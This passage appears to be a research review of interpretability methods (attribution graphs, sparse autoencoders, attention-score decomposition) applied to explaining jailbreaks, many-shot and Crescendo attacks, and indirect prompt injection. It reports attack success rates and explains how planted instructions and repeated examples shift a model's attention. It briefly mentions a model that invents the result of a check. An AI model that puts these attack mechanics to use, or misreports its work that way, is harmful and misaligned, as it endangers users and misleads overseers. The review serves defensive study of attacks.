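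The standard pruning thresholds reduced the graph to about 1,300 nodes and 110,000 edges. That is still too much to read, so Der and colleagues started from the repetitive output, followed the strongest edges back by hand and grouped similar features. They found this chain:

| Layer | Feature |
|---|---|
| 21 | repetitive or looping text |
| 16 | jailbreak prompts that try to override safety rules |
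| 11 | the design and history of nuclear weapons |
| 6 | standard disclaimers about AI safety and limitations |

The features at layers 6 and 11 were active in earlier turns. When Der and colleagues tried to build a similar chain from per-token features aggregated over each turn, they found no feature for adversarial prompts. The strongest edges into the repetition feature came from features such as "chemical compound names" and "JSON", which don't make a coherent explanation.

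This promising demonstration traces a 14-turn conversation back to recognisable topics, but it doesn't yet explain a jailbreak. The traced output is the degenerate text, not the first compliant answer, so the graph gives little evidence about why the model stopped refusing. To explain that, an investigator would have to trace the turn in which the model first complied and add the missing refusal features, as with short prompts.

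The chain needs more evidence even as an account of the repetition. Der and colleagues chose the conversation and built the chain by hand, and they judged its coherence from descriptions written by a language model. They report no intervention on this chain, so we don't know whether suppressing the jailbreak feature would have stopped the repetition. The feature could be active only because the conversation contained a jailbreak.

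Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) point out in *ReSAE* that SAEs trained separately on different layers can each use features to represent the same information as the model carries it forward. Some of the edges between layers, even strong ones, may therefore also show only that a concept was still present, not that one concept led to another.

The failure of the per-token features is also weaker evidence than it looks. In a separate experiment at layer 19, Der and colleagues' own per-token SAE had features for jailbroken personas and harmful role-play prompts. That SAE was trained on assistant turns at a different layer, so the experiments aren't directly comparable. But per-token SAEs can evidently learn such features, and the missing one may be absent only because these four SAEs happened not to learn it.

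### Finding the relevant paragraph of a system prompt

Der and colleagues also tested whether turn-level graphs can show which part of a context matters for a given reply. Claude wrote a system prompt (the instructions a model receives before the user's first message) with 12 paragraphs, each containing a different instruction. It also wrote eight user queries, each aimed at one paragraph. For instance, a question about multiplication was aimed at the instruction to show mathematical working step by step.

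Der and colleagues treated each paragraph of the system prompt as a turn. For every query, they calculated each paragraph's share of the total attribution from the system prompt, then subtracted its share in a graph for a neutral query. The baseline in the table is for turn-averaged features, and the shifts are in percentage points.

| Targeted paragraph | Baseline share | Turn-averaged shift | Per-token shift | Nested shift |
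|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: identity | 20.2% | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| 2: marine biology | 13.8% | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 4: cooking | 9.1% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 5: politics | 8.5% | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 6: crisis line | 6.2% | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 8: knowledge cutoff | 5.1% | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 10: poetry | 4.4% | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 12: mathematics | 6.2% | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The targeted paragraph's share rose in all 24 comparisons. If the shifts were random, even the eight comparisons for a single type of feature would all show a rise only once in 256 times. So the graphs depend on which instruction is relevant.

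The shifts are small, however, and without the neutral query the graphs would often point to the wrong paragraph. An even split would give each paragraph 8.3%, and four of the eight targeted paragraphs were still below that after the shift. Someone investigating an injection would need a good neutral version of the transcript to see the effect, and other differences between the two versions could easily hide a change of half a percentage point.

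How the shares are defined may explain part of this. A paragraph's share counts every edge that starts from its features, including edges to later paragraphs. The model reads the system prompt before the query, so those edges can't depend on the query. They would also give early paragraphs larger shares, because more text follows them, and the baseline shares do fall steadily from the first paragraph to the tenth. If nine tenths of the attribution came from such edges, a 1-point shift in the overall share would be a 10-point shift in the part that can change. Counting only each paragraph's influence on the reply would be a better test.

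The three types of feature did about equally well. The per-token shift was larger than the turn-averaged shift for five queries and smaller for two. Averaging made the graph smaller without making it better or much worse at finding the relevant paragraph.

### Testing the edges by intervention

Der and colleagues checked the edges on 300 conversations held out from the training data, 100 each of two, four and six turns. For each type of feature, they took the 40 strongest edges between layers in every graph, for a total of 36,000 interventions. In each intervention, they added a unit vector in the source feature's direction at every token of the source turn and measured the change in the target's pre-activation.

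In every graph, the sign of the change matched the sign of the edge for at least 95% of the edges. The sizes matched less well. Per-token features had the highest rank correlation between edges and effects, and nested features had the highest linear correlation. Turn-averaged features did worse, though Der and colleagues still describe the agreement as substantial across all three feature types. The correlations also fell as conversations got longer. Der and colleagues think longer sequences accumulate more of the nonlinear effects that a gradient misses.

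The way edges are scaled may be another reason. The intervention adds one unit at every token, but an edge is scaled by the feature's activation and divided by the length of the source turn. Even in a linear model, the intervention's effect would equal the edge times |T_A| / α, so two equal edges would have different effects if one came from a longer turn. Longer conversations have more turns, and the lengths of those turns probably vary more, which could lower the correlation without any nonlinearity. Dividing each measured effect by the turn's length and multiplying it by the activation would distinguish this explanation from nonlinearity.

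The test also covers only the strongest edges of each graph. That makes sense for checking a chain of strong edges, but it doesn't test whether weak edges are accurate, and a many-shot attack may act mostly through weak edges.

The test also measured only changes in pre-activations, not which features were active afterward. In *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026), zeroing a single feature changed which features were active at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. Features that switched on or off accounted for most of the total change, and a standard attribution graph misses them because it keeps the original set of active features. In a jailbreak, the features that switch on or off could include the missing refusal features.

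Li studied single tokens, using five pairs of SAEs on very small models, so the exact rates may not hold for turns. But Li's SAEs keep a fixed number of the strongest features, and those of Der and colleagues use a similar rule. On one pair, predicting the new set of active features reduced the median error from 0.739 to 0.121. In a test on verb agreement, however, the corrected features predicted the model's output less accurately than the uncorrected ones, so the correction doesn't yet solve the problem.

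### Scores that rise with length

For unpruned graphs of the same 300 conversations, Der and colleagues calculated the completeness and replacement scores that Ameisen and colleagues introduced. At every conversation length, nested features scored highest on both, followed by per-token features and then turn-averaged ones. Both scores rose as the conversations got longer.

That is the opposite of what Zenity Labs feared for replacement scores on long prompts. But six turns of ordinary chat is still fairly short, and the SAEs were trained on the same kind of conversation. Der and colleagues suggest that longer conversations may spread the computation over more feature nodes, or that token embeddings may account for less of the influence, but they haven't tested either idea.

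Both scores describe only the graph's own linear account, so their rise doesn't mean that graphs of longer conversations are more accurate. The interventions test whether that account matches the model, and the match got worse as conversations got longer. A graph could therefore have few errors by its own measure and still poorly predict what would happen if someone changed the model.

The nested SAE looks like the better choice for graphs. It scored highest on both measures, its edges had the best linear correlation with the interventions, and it keeps the positions where each feature was active. It can also use one node per turn, so the graph need not be larger. The main thing missing is a readable example, because Der and colleagues describe the 14-turn chain only for turn-averaged features and the failed attempt only for per-token ones.

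### One sentence in a long tool result

An indirect prompt injection is probably the hardest case for averaging. Suppose a 2,000-token tool result contains a 20-token instruction from an attacker. A feature with an activation of 20 on those tokens and zero elsewhere has an average activation of 0.2. It competes for one of about 128 places with features for the document's topic, language and format, which are active throughout.

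Der and colleagues tested two documents of about 27,000 and 30,000 tokens, treating each as a single turn roughly 150 times the average length in training. The turn-averaged features identified more of the main topics than per-token features did. But the two documents were chosen from around 50, and their subjects ran through the whole text, which an injection does not.

The closest measurement comes from a different method, the natural language autoencoder, in which one network describes a model's activation in plain language and another tries to reconstruct the activation from the description. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) averaged the activations of Qwen3-8B over windows of different widths and checked what information the descriptions still contained.

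The effect of widening the window depended on how widely the information was spread. In one task, the model had been trained to keep a word secret, and descriptions mentioned the word mostly at the start of the assistant's turn. Wider windows made the word steadily harder to recover. In another task, the model had invented the result of a clerical check, and signs that it knew this were about equally common throughout the invented passage. Wider windows helped until they were longer than the passage, and then the signal faded. The second task's results were noisy, but the pattern is what one would expect from averaging.

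By this reasoning, a 20-token injection should show up best in a window of about 20 tokens. Averaging over turns may work much better for a gradual escalation, because its topic and tone can run through whole turns. In a many-shot prompt, the assistant complies in every example, so that pattern should survive averaging even when the wording of each example is lost.

An injection could still be detectable after averaging, because later tokens of the tool result may carry information about the injected instruction, and the assistant's next turn may represent the task the attacker wanted. The edits to a Qwen model described earlier also suggest that an injection's effect spreads beyond one token. A turn-level graph might then show that the model had taken on a new task without showing where it came from.

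The SAE's training data also affects reconstruction error. When Der and colleagues trained SAEs only on assistant turns, the error was 1.5 to 3 times as high on user turns as on assistant turns. At layer 21, it was 0.272 on user turns and 0.088 on assistant turns. Training on both reduced the error on user turns to 0.101. Tool results differ from both, so an SAE for agent transcripts would probably need to be trained on them too.

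*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) deals with the same dilution in probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations. An average over a long context can hide a short harmful passage, so the proposed probes use the highest score of any token, or of any window of ten tokens. A graph could use short windows too. Cutting the 2,000-token tool result into 100 windows would give it up to 51,200 nodes instead of 512, still far fewer than the roughly one million in a per-token graph at the same four layers.

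An investigator could also start with wide windows and split only those with the most influence. In a 200-token window, the injection would make up 10% of the average instead of 1%. However, the injection may have so little influence in the first graph that its window never gets split. The nested SAE may help because it keeps activations at individual tokens, although summing them would again favour features that are active throughout.

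### Related work on longer spans

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) later found similar benefits in *Beyond Token Scale*, where they trained SAEs on Qwen3.5-9B-Base activations averaged over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. Of 1,000 randomly chosen features, 34.8% represented a high-level concept, compared with 17.2% for an ordinary SAE trained on the same text. The judges counted a feature only if no simple rule about wording or punctuation explained it.

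The chunk features also depended less on particular words. One feature for backtracking, which means dropping one plan and trying another, still detected 66% of such passages with words like "wait" removed, while the token-level features detected fewer than 5%. An investigator would want this kind of feature for a jailbreak that avoids obvious words.

Wang and colleagues note that averaging preserves some surface detail along with the meaning. They therefore trained another SAE to predict the average of a neighbouring chunk. It was best at finding passages from the same document, with the right one among its top five results 77.0% of the time. This training favours whatever two neighbouring passages share, so in a multi-turn attack the SAE might miss the turn where the request changes.

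Their evidence supports the claim about features, but they tested retrieval, classification and steering, not attribution graphs. They also ran each chunk through the model separately, so the model could not attend to earlier text, and the features would still need to be tested in full conversations.

Two papers from March 2026, a few months before the work of Der and colleagues, use other units. *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (2026) averages over reasoning prompts and trains a much smaller SAE, with 256 features, on the older GPT-2 Medium. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) encodes each reasoning step together with everything before it, so that the features represent what the step adds. This encoding could suit escalation, where a turn may look harmless until it is compared with the conversation so far.

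As of December 2026, no other group appears to have repeated the turn-level graph experiments. The obvious next step would be to trace successful and failed multi-turn attacks from the first compliant answer, using nested features, and to intervene on whole turns.

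## Experiments that trace why the model attends where it does

Attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, so they can't show why a head read from a particular position. Ameisen and colleagues chose case-study prompts where this does little harm, but they also found many prompts where it makes the graph essentially useless. Current tools still have this limit, and Hanna and Ameisen froze attention patterns in the same way in 2026.

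### What frozen attention hides

Ameisen and colleagues give the example of the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". In the graph, features on the earlier "Sally" token have direct edges to "say Sally" features and to the output. The model evidently copied the name, but the graph doesn't show why it attended to that token. It probably did so because the word before "Sally" matches the last word of the prompt. Attention heads that do this kind of matching are called induction heads, and researchers had explained them before attribution graphs existed. Ameisen and colleagues concede that the graph could count as a step backwards here.

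In a second example, the user asks when World War II ended and offers three dates, labelled A to C. Haiku correctly answers "B". The graph traces this answer to the letter itself and to a feature on the tokens after it, which explains little about how the model chose between the options. Ameisen and colleagues then found three "correct answer" features that were active on the right date, and interventions showed that the answer depended on them. They suspected that these features attract attention from heads at the end of the prompt, but the graph could not confirm this.

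A many-shot jailbreak gives the model hundreds of patterns to match. A graph of the reply's first word might have edges from the opening words of earlier answers, which would show that the model was imitating them, but not whether the heads attended to those answers because of their topic, dialogue format or agreeable tone. A defence that targets one of these cues might not affect the others.

With a prompt injection, the graph might trace an email address in the model's next tool call back to a web page. But the investigator wants to know why the model took its next action from that page rather than from the user's request, which was also in the context.

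### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Four months after the original method, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, added a way to explain attention. A head gives each earlier position a score, then converts the scores into weights that sum to 1. Leaving out a constant scaling factor, the score is

s = x_qᵀ W_QK x_k,

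where x_q is the residual stream at the query position (the one doing the reading), x_k is the residual stream at the key position (the one that may be read), and W_QK combines the head's query and key weights.

An SAE describes each residual stream as a sum of active features plus a bias and an error. Substituting these sums and multiplying out gives

s = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (v_iᵀ W_QK v_j) + terms with a bias or an error.

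Here a_i and b_j are the activations of feature i at the query and feature j at the key, and v_i and v_j are the features' directions. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features. Kamath and colleagues call this decomposition QK attribution.

In this invented example, an agent is about to choose its next action, and the key position is on an instruction planted in a web page.

| Query-side feature (activation) | Key-side feature (activation) | Effect per unit | Contribution |
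|---|---|---|---|
| "choosing an action" (2.0) | "instruction" (3.0) | 0.8 | 4.8 |
| "choosing an action" (2.0) | "text from a web page" (2.0) | −0.5 | −2.0 |
| "email task" (1.0) | "instruction" (3.0) | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| "email task" (1.0) | "text from a web page" (2.0) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| bias and error terms | | | 0.1 |
| **Score** | | | **3.5** |

The head attends to instructions, but less strongly when they are in text from a web page. If the attacker's wording kept the "text from a web page" feature inactive, the score would rise to 5.5. An ordinary graph would show only that more information flowed from the planted instruction, whereas the list of pairs would show that the web-page feature was missing.

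Some models use rotary position embeddings, which change the query and key weights according to the distance between the two positions. Kamath and colleagues expect the method to extend to these models, but part of the attention score then comes from position rather than features.

### Which heads carry an edge

A model has hundreds of heads, so an investigator also needs to know which ones matter for a given edge. This is hard to calculate in a transcoder graph, where an edge can cross many layers and pass through a different head in each. With 32 heads per layer, an edge that crosses five layers can take 33⁵ routes, or about 39 million, because it can pass through any one head or none in each layer.

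Kamath and colleagues avoid this by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. An edge can then pass through several heads side by side but never through a chain of them. Its attention part is a sum over heads, and the contribution of head h is

a_s a_t (v_tᵀ O_h V_h v_s) × attention_h(p_s, p_t).

The source and target features have activations a_s and a_t, directions v_s and v_t, and positions p_s and p_t. O_h V_h is the head's OV computation, and the last factor is its attention weight. Kamath and colleagues call each head's contribution to an edge a head loading. An investigator can pick an important edge, find the heads with the highest loadings, and list the feature pairs that contribute to those heads' attention scores.

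The edges in this design pass through the real MLPs. Because the MLPs are nonlinear, the edges may hold only for the exact prompt or be hard to interpret. The graph also needs features at every layer. At 100 active features per layer, a 30-layer model has 3,000 feature nodes per token, about 13 times the 235 of the cross-layer transcoder for Haiku. Kamath and colleagues tried two designs that gave attention layers their own features, but reconstruction errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs.

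### What the method found on short prompts

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a small set of heads carries the edges from "Sally" to the output. Their attention scores come from a general search for names and a narrower search for names of aunts and uncles. Earlier heads mark "Sally" as an aunt's name by matching "first name" features on that token with features for titles, such as "Aunt" or "Mr.", on the token before it.

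To test this, Kamath and colleagues changed the heads with high loadings, about 3% to 10% of all heads, so that they could no longer match the "name of aunt or uncle" features on the "Sally" token. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and suggested generic aunt names. They think they had to change so many heads because later heads compensate when one stops attending. When they froze the other heads' attention, changing fewer than half as many was enough.

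As with the interchangeable sentences in the Crescendo experiment, changing one head may therefore have no effect on the reply, even if the model normally relies on that head. Ameisen and colleagues raise the related concern that the interesting behaviour may be spread over several heads, and that looking at each one alone could mislead.

The multiple-choice prompt largely confirmed Kamath and colleagues' earlier guess that the important heads tend to attend to correct answers, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a choice between options. Weakening the "correct answer" features on option B and adding them to another option shifted the model's answer. But error nodes hid the inputs coming from other tokens, so they could trace only part of how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

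The most useful case for comparing an attack with a refused request is a pair of questions about the colour of a banana. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether it is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, the decisive features receive strong input from rather generic features on the "banana" token, and the differences between those inputs don't explain the opposite answers. The graphs also differ in which heads carry the edges. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another set when it doesn't.

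Steering a "red" feature up and a "yellow" feature down, only where these heads form their queries, made the first set attend less and the second set attend more, and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. An attack and a refused request could likewise have nearly the same active features but different active heads. Comparing only features, as most of the jailbreak studies above do, would then miss the cause.

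All of these prompts are a few lines long at most, and none is an attack. Kamath and colleagues also set aside the effect of position, which would matter if the context contained several aunts. They describe the method as somewhat brute force and would like to use it to study how a model picks up a task from examples in its prompt (in-context learning), an ability that many-shot jailbreaks exploit.

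### The cost of listing every pair

If 100 features are active at the query and 100 at the key, one head has 10,000 feature pairs. A single query that can attend to 10,000 earlier tokens has 100 million pairs per head. Across the 512 heads of a 16-layer model with 32 heads per layer, that is 51 billion values, or about 205 GB at 4 bytes each. Explaining every query in the prompt would take roughly 500 billion pairs per head. All of this is in addition to what the graph itself requires.

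An investigator can avoid most of this work by listing pairs only for the positions with the strongest attention, since the attention weights for one query take little compute. Twenty positions in each of ten heads would give 2 million pairs. This works for an injection if the heads attend strongly to it. However, it leaves out positions that received little attention, such as a system prompt's rule against following instructions in web pages, and the attack may have worked mainly because the model ignored that rule.

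Another shortcut is to treat the query as a whole. The investigator multiplies x_q by W_QK once, then takes the dot product of the result with each key-side feature. This covers every position with 100 values each, or 1 million per head for 10,000 tokens. It shows which key-side features raised or lowered the attention score, but not which query-side features they matched. The investigator can then compute the full feature pairs for the few positions that look interesting.

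### Competition between positions

QK attribution explains a position's score, but the head's attention weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions. The softmax function converts scores into weights:

weight of position j = exp(s_j) / Σ_i exp(s_i).

Raising the attention score for one position lowers the attention weight on every other position, which Kamath and colleagues list as a limitation. Their method gives attributions for every position, including negative ones, but an investigator has to search by hand for the competing positions that mattered.

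When only two positions matter, it is enough to compare their scores, because the ratio of their attention weights is exp(s_j − s_i) whatever the rest of the context contains. In the agent example, suppose the user's request has a score of 4.5 and the planted instruction has a score of 3.5. The instruction then gets 0.37 times as much attention as the request. With the "text from a web page" feature inactive, the instruction's score rises to 5.5 and it gets 2.7 times as much. The investigator can subtract one list of feature pairs from the other to see exactly which pairs account for the change.

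With hundreds of similar examples, the number of positions competing for attention can matter more than any single feature pair. Suppose a head at the end of a many-shot prompt scores a harmful word in the final request at 9 and one position in each example answer at 5, with all other scores low enough to ignore.

| Examples | Weight of each example | Weight of all examples | Weight of final request |
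|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.7% | 8.4% | 91.6% |
| 50 | 1.0% | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| 256 | 0.3% | 82.4% | 17.6% |

The request receives four fifths less attention in the last row than in the first, although its score and the feature pairs that produce it are the same. A list of QK attributions for the request would therefore be identical in both rows. Removing one of the 256 examples would raise the request's weight by only 0.06 points.

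Grouping the examples makes the effect visible. For m examples with equal scores, the logarithm of the ratio between their total weight and the request's weight is

s_example − s_request + ln m.

Going from 1 example to 256 has the same effect as raising a single example's score by ln 256, or about 5.5. An investigator could report the ln m term next to the feature pairs. If the scores differ, the logarithm of the sum of exp(s_i) over the examples replaces s_example + ln m.

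These numbers are invented, and Kamath and colleagues did not test whether any real head behaves this way. But the example shows one way a long attack could cause a drop in attention like the one in the lock example, without changing how the model represents the request.

### Tracing attention through thousands of tokens

Two groups have tried to make attention easier to study by keeping only a few links between tokens. Rosser, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), in *Stream*, prune the links of an existing model while it processes a prompt. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, retrain a model so that it uses fewer links. Neither group reports testing an attack.

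| Study and model | Context, in tokens | Links removed | Behaviour preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosser and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, maths reasoning | 3,000 to 10,000 | 97% to 99% | next two output tokens |
| Rosser and colleagues, Gemma 3 1B, finding a hidden fact | 1,000 to 20,000 | 90% to 96% | two tokens of the fact |
| Draye and colleagues, GPT-2 | 64 | 99.78% | prediction loss of 3.50, originally 3.48 |
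| Draye and colleagues, OLMo-7B | 512 | 99.56% | prediction loss of 2.29, originally 2.24 |

*Stream* handles contexts as long as many real attacks. Storing one head's full attention pattern for 100,000 tokens takes 20 GB, so Rosser and colleagues never build it. They divide the context into blocks, typically of 32 tokens, and keep only k earlier blocks for each block of queries. The algorithm finds these in a few steps:

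1. split the earlier context into k equal stretches;
2. cut each stretch in half and score each half by its first block;
3. keep the k best halves and repeat until each is a single block.

They then search for the smallest k at which the model still produces the same two output tokens. Computing time grows only slightly faster than context length, and memory grows in proportion to it. For the reasoning texts, the pruned patterns took 28,000 to 68,000 times less memory than the full ones. Much of that saving probably comes from storing one entry for each 32-by-32 block, which covers 1,024 pairs of tokens.

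The shortcut in step 2 could make the algorithm miss an injected instruction. A 10,000-token transcript has 313 blocks. If k is 10, the first round scores only 20 of them, and a 20-token instruction may lie in one of the other 293. The algorithm then drops the instruction unless the block that represents its half scores well. The hidden-fact test is similar, and the path to the fact survived pruning. But the search for k stopped only once the model could retrieve that fact, and an investigator doesn't always know which text to look for.

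The pruning also discards a larger share of earlier blocks towards the end of the context, because every query block keeps the same number, k. In some settings, the model failed to retrieve facts from near the end of contexts longer than 8,000 tokens. A jailbreak's final request and the reply are also at the end of the context. Rosser and colleagues suggest letting k vary.

The test of two matching tokens could give a misleading result for a many-shot attack. If the model would comply after 20 examples, the search may settle on a k that keeps only about 20. Those examples would be sufficient for the attack but may differ from the ones the full model used. Pruning can also change how attention is divided among positions. The attention method that *Stream* builds on prunes before the softmax, so the remaining positions share the weight of the discarded ones. In the invented example above, keeping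 the final request and 5 of the 256 examples would raise the request's weight from 17.6% to 91.6%.

Two tokens may also be too few for an attack whose outcome changes later in the output, as in the Haiku jailbreak. Rosser and colleagues found that a k large enough to reproduce two tokens usually reproduced the whole output, but an investigator would have to check this for a jailbreak.

In one of their smaller experiments, on a 1,000-token prompt, the model found the hidden fact with k = 6 but not with k = 3. Subtracting the k = 3 links from the k = 6 links left two routes from the fact to the output, one through two blocks in the middle of the context and one through the last few blocks. An investigator could likewise compare a k at which the model complies with a smaller one at which it refuses. The comparison would be informative if the model really refused, but incoherent text would only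 mean that the pruning had broken the model.

Rosser and colleagues don't claim that these links are causal, and their method leaves out the MLPs. An investigator could use it to choose which positions to examine, but would still need features and interventions for an explanation.

### Choosing heads by how far they read

Tracing could also focus on the heads that read from distant text. *Autonomy-of-Heads* (2026) measures how far back each head of Qwen2.5-7B attends at context lengths from 4,000 to 100,000 tokens, and finds that the pattern across heads is largely the same at every length. Retrieval collapsed when the long-range heads could see only the start of the context and the most recent tokens, while the same restriction on the short-range heads had little effect. If this holds for attacks, a researcher could find the long-range heads once and examine only those when tracing the influence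 of an early turn or a tool result.

Using a related measure, Rosser and colleagues looked for heads that focus sharply on a few blocks and found different ones at different context lengths. The two results are compatible, since a head can consistently read far back without focusing on a few places. But a list of important heads from short prompts may not apply to long ones.

### Models with fewer links to explain

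Draye and colleagues give each link between two tokens a gate that is either open or closed. Training reduces the number of open gates while holding the model's prediction loss near a target. The retrained OLMo-7B keeps 0.44% of its links and performs about as well as the original on the benchmarks they tried.

The retrained models are much easier to analyse. On a task that involves copying a sequence of letters, 9 heads account for 90% of the sparse GPT-2's preference for the right answer, compared with 61 in the original. Across ten attribution graphs, explaining 90% of an edge took 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions and 3.4 times fewer heads. Working out which links carried the edges took several minutes per graph, down from several hours.

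On a prompt asking for the opposite of "large", five heads in the retrained model carried most of the effect from "large" to "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. All five read from the same token. The features behind their queries and keys agreed with what Kamath and colleagues had found on a similar prompt, which is some evidence that the retrained model still solves the task in a similar way.

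For a jailbreak, the main drawback is the retraining. The investigator wants to know why the deployed model complied, and a retrained one may respond to the attack differently or refuse it. Draye and colleagues leave tasks that need very dense or long-range attention to future work, and a many-shot attack may be such a task. Keeping even 0.44% of the links at 10,000 tokens would leave about 220,000 per head. The gates also act after the softmax, so a position with a closed gate still takes weight from the others.

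Some newer models have sparse attention built in, so they don't need retraining. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (2026) describes a model that selects a small fraction of the context for each query. In a test with a hidden fact, its attention concentrated on the task description, the question and above all the fact itself. Positions outside the selection have no attention weight, so an investigator would have fewer positions to check. But a separate component makes the selection, so explaining an attack would also mean explaining that component's choices.

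### Attention as part of the graph

The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University instead adds attention to the graph as a new type of node. Its Complete Replacement Models combine transcoders with LORSA (low-rank sparse attention), a sparse replacement for the attention layers. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Neuronpedia users can now generate such graphs for Qwen3-1.7B. For each attention node, the software lists the query-side and key-side features that contributed most to its attention, singly and in pairs.

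This makes QK attribution available to researchers outside Anthropic on an open model. The announcement's example is the short question about Dallas and the capital of its state, and it reports no results on long prompts or attacks. Kamath and colleagues abandoned similar designs because errors accumulated, so errors in the attention replacement may be a problem on long prompts. The new nodes also enlarge the graph, so for a long transcript, researchers would still need to prune heavily or trace only a few steps.

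## Measurements of long attacks without graphs

Researchers have measured attacks with hundreds of examples or many turns without building graphs. They track the probability of a harmful reply, read the model's activations, or change part of the context and run the model again. These studies cover far more real long attacks than the graph studies. They give good evidence that a long context changes how a model represents a harmful request, but much less about the steps in between.

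### Probes, attention maps and ablations

Researchers train a probe to detect a property, such as harmfulness, from a model's activations. If the probe works on new text, the activations contain information that correlates with the property. But the model may not use that information, and the probe may have learned to detect something else that was common in the harmful training examples, such as a topic or a writing style.

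An attention map shows how much weight each head puts on each position. It doesn't show what the head copied or whether that affected the output. Suppose a head puts a weight of 0.30 on an injected sentence and 0.05 on the user's request. If a weight of 1 on the injection would change the next action's logit by 0.1, and a weight of 1 on the request would change it by 2.0, their contributions are 0.03 and 0.10. The injection gets six times the attention but has less than a third of the effect. The map also doesn't explain why the weights are what they are, which is what QK attribution is for.

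To ablate a span of context, a researcher removes or replaces it and runs the model again, which measures the effect on the output directly. As Li points out, a rerun gives the exact effect of one intervention, while an attribution graph gives a first-order estimate for all of them at once. A rerun also takes little compute. If a single 20-token span in a 10,000-token transcript is responsible for an attack, an investigator can find it in about nine reruns by halving the suspect text each time. A full graph of the same transcript would take about 2.35 million backward passes.

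The halving search can fail if several spans are each enough to produce the result, as the sentences were in the Crescendo experiment. As with whole turns, replacing the span with harmless text of equal length is a better test than deleting it. Even a clear result shows only that the span mattered, and identifying the features that carried its influence would require a graph.

### Reading the many-shot power law

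Anil and colleagues fitted a power law, C n^(−α) + K, where n is the number of examples. C sets the starting level, α sets how fast the model learns from the examples, and K is the level the curve approaches as n grows. They plotted their fits but did not choose a standard set of values, so the values used here, C = 6, α = 0.5 and K = 0, are invented.

| Examples | Average negative log-probability | Corresponding probability |
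|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.2% |
| 4 | 3 | 5% |
| 16 | 1.5 | 22% |
| 64 | 0.75 | 47% |
| 256 | 0.375 | 69% |

Quadrupling the number of examples halves the quantity. The probability is for one particular reply, so it is tiny for a long reply, and only the trend is informative.

Measuring the curve takes little compute. One forward pass over a prompt with 256 examples gives the log-probability of each answer, and each answer has a different number of examples before it.

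Anil and colleagues also counted harmful replies from Claude 2.0 to four categories of request:

| Examples | Violent or hateful | Deceptive | Discriminatory | Illegal or regulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| 32 | 3.9% | 18.4% | 8.2% | 11.7% |
| 128 | 28.9% | 51.2% | 64.5% | 39.8% |
| 205 | 39.1% | 72.7% | 67.6% | 57.4% |

From these counts alone, the attack seems to switch on somewhere after eight examples. But the log-probability improves smoothly from the start.

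Safety training mostly raised C and left α about the same, whether it was ordinary fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or training on many-shot attacks with up to ten examples. With the invented values, if C doubles, an attacker needs 256 examples instead of 64 to reach the same probability. Halving α instead would raise the number to 4,096. Training therefore seems to have made the model start further from compliance without changing how it learns from the examples.

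The same kind of curve describes harmless tasks, such as answering trivia questions. Anil and colleagues also derived power laws from two simplified models of induction heads, but left testing whether real models use these mechanisms for future work. Comparing the graphs of a harmful many-shot prompt and a harmless one could help. If the same heads and features collect information from the examples in both, the attack probably relies on ordinary in-context learning.

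One of their experiments does measure the model's activations. They replaced the labels "user" and "assistant" with unrelated words, such as two kinds of fruit, and compared the activations on those words with a direction that separates the real labels. Over the first few exchanges, the activations moved towards the correct role, even when the conversation began with the roles reversed. So the model learns the dialogue format from the context, and features for that format could account for part of the influence attributed to the examples in a graph.

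### Why more examples make a stronger attack

In *PANDAS* (2025), Ma, Pan and Farahmand found that more examples did not always make the attack more successful on open models released after the original study. They suggest that developers may have trained some models against attacks of a particular length. The power law did hold for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, but it describes log-probabilities, which can rise while the rate of successful replies stays flat or falls.

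Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, compared attacks on models from 2024 and 2025. These are the success rates on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, with no added defence:

| Model | Many-shot, 32 examples | Crescendo |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.5% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.5% | 48.8% |
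| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 46.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 57.0% |

The many-shot figures for the two small models are uncertain. In another experiment, Chen and colleagues report a 63.5% attack success rate on Llama at 64 examples, and the rate on Qwen rises from 22.0% at 32 examples to 39.5% at 256. The larger models resist the plain many-shot attack much better, and it succeeded only 12.1% of the time on DeepSeek-V3 at 256 examples. But escalation works about half the time on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

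To study the mechanism, Chen and colleagues put the same harmful request after 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful examples and recorded the activations at the last token. They projected these onto the two directions that best captured the variation among ordinary harmful and harmless prompts. After one example, the request's activations lay among those of harmful prompts. They moved steadily as the number of examples increased, and after 16 they formed a separate cluster on the harmless side. Both small models showed this pattern.

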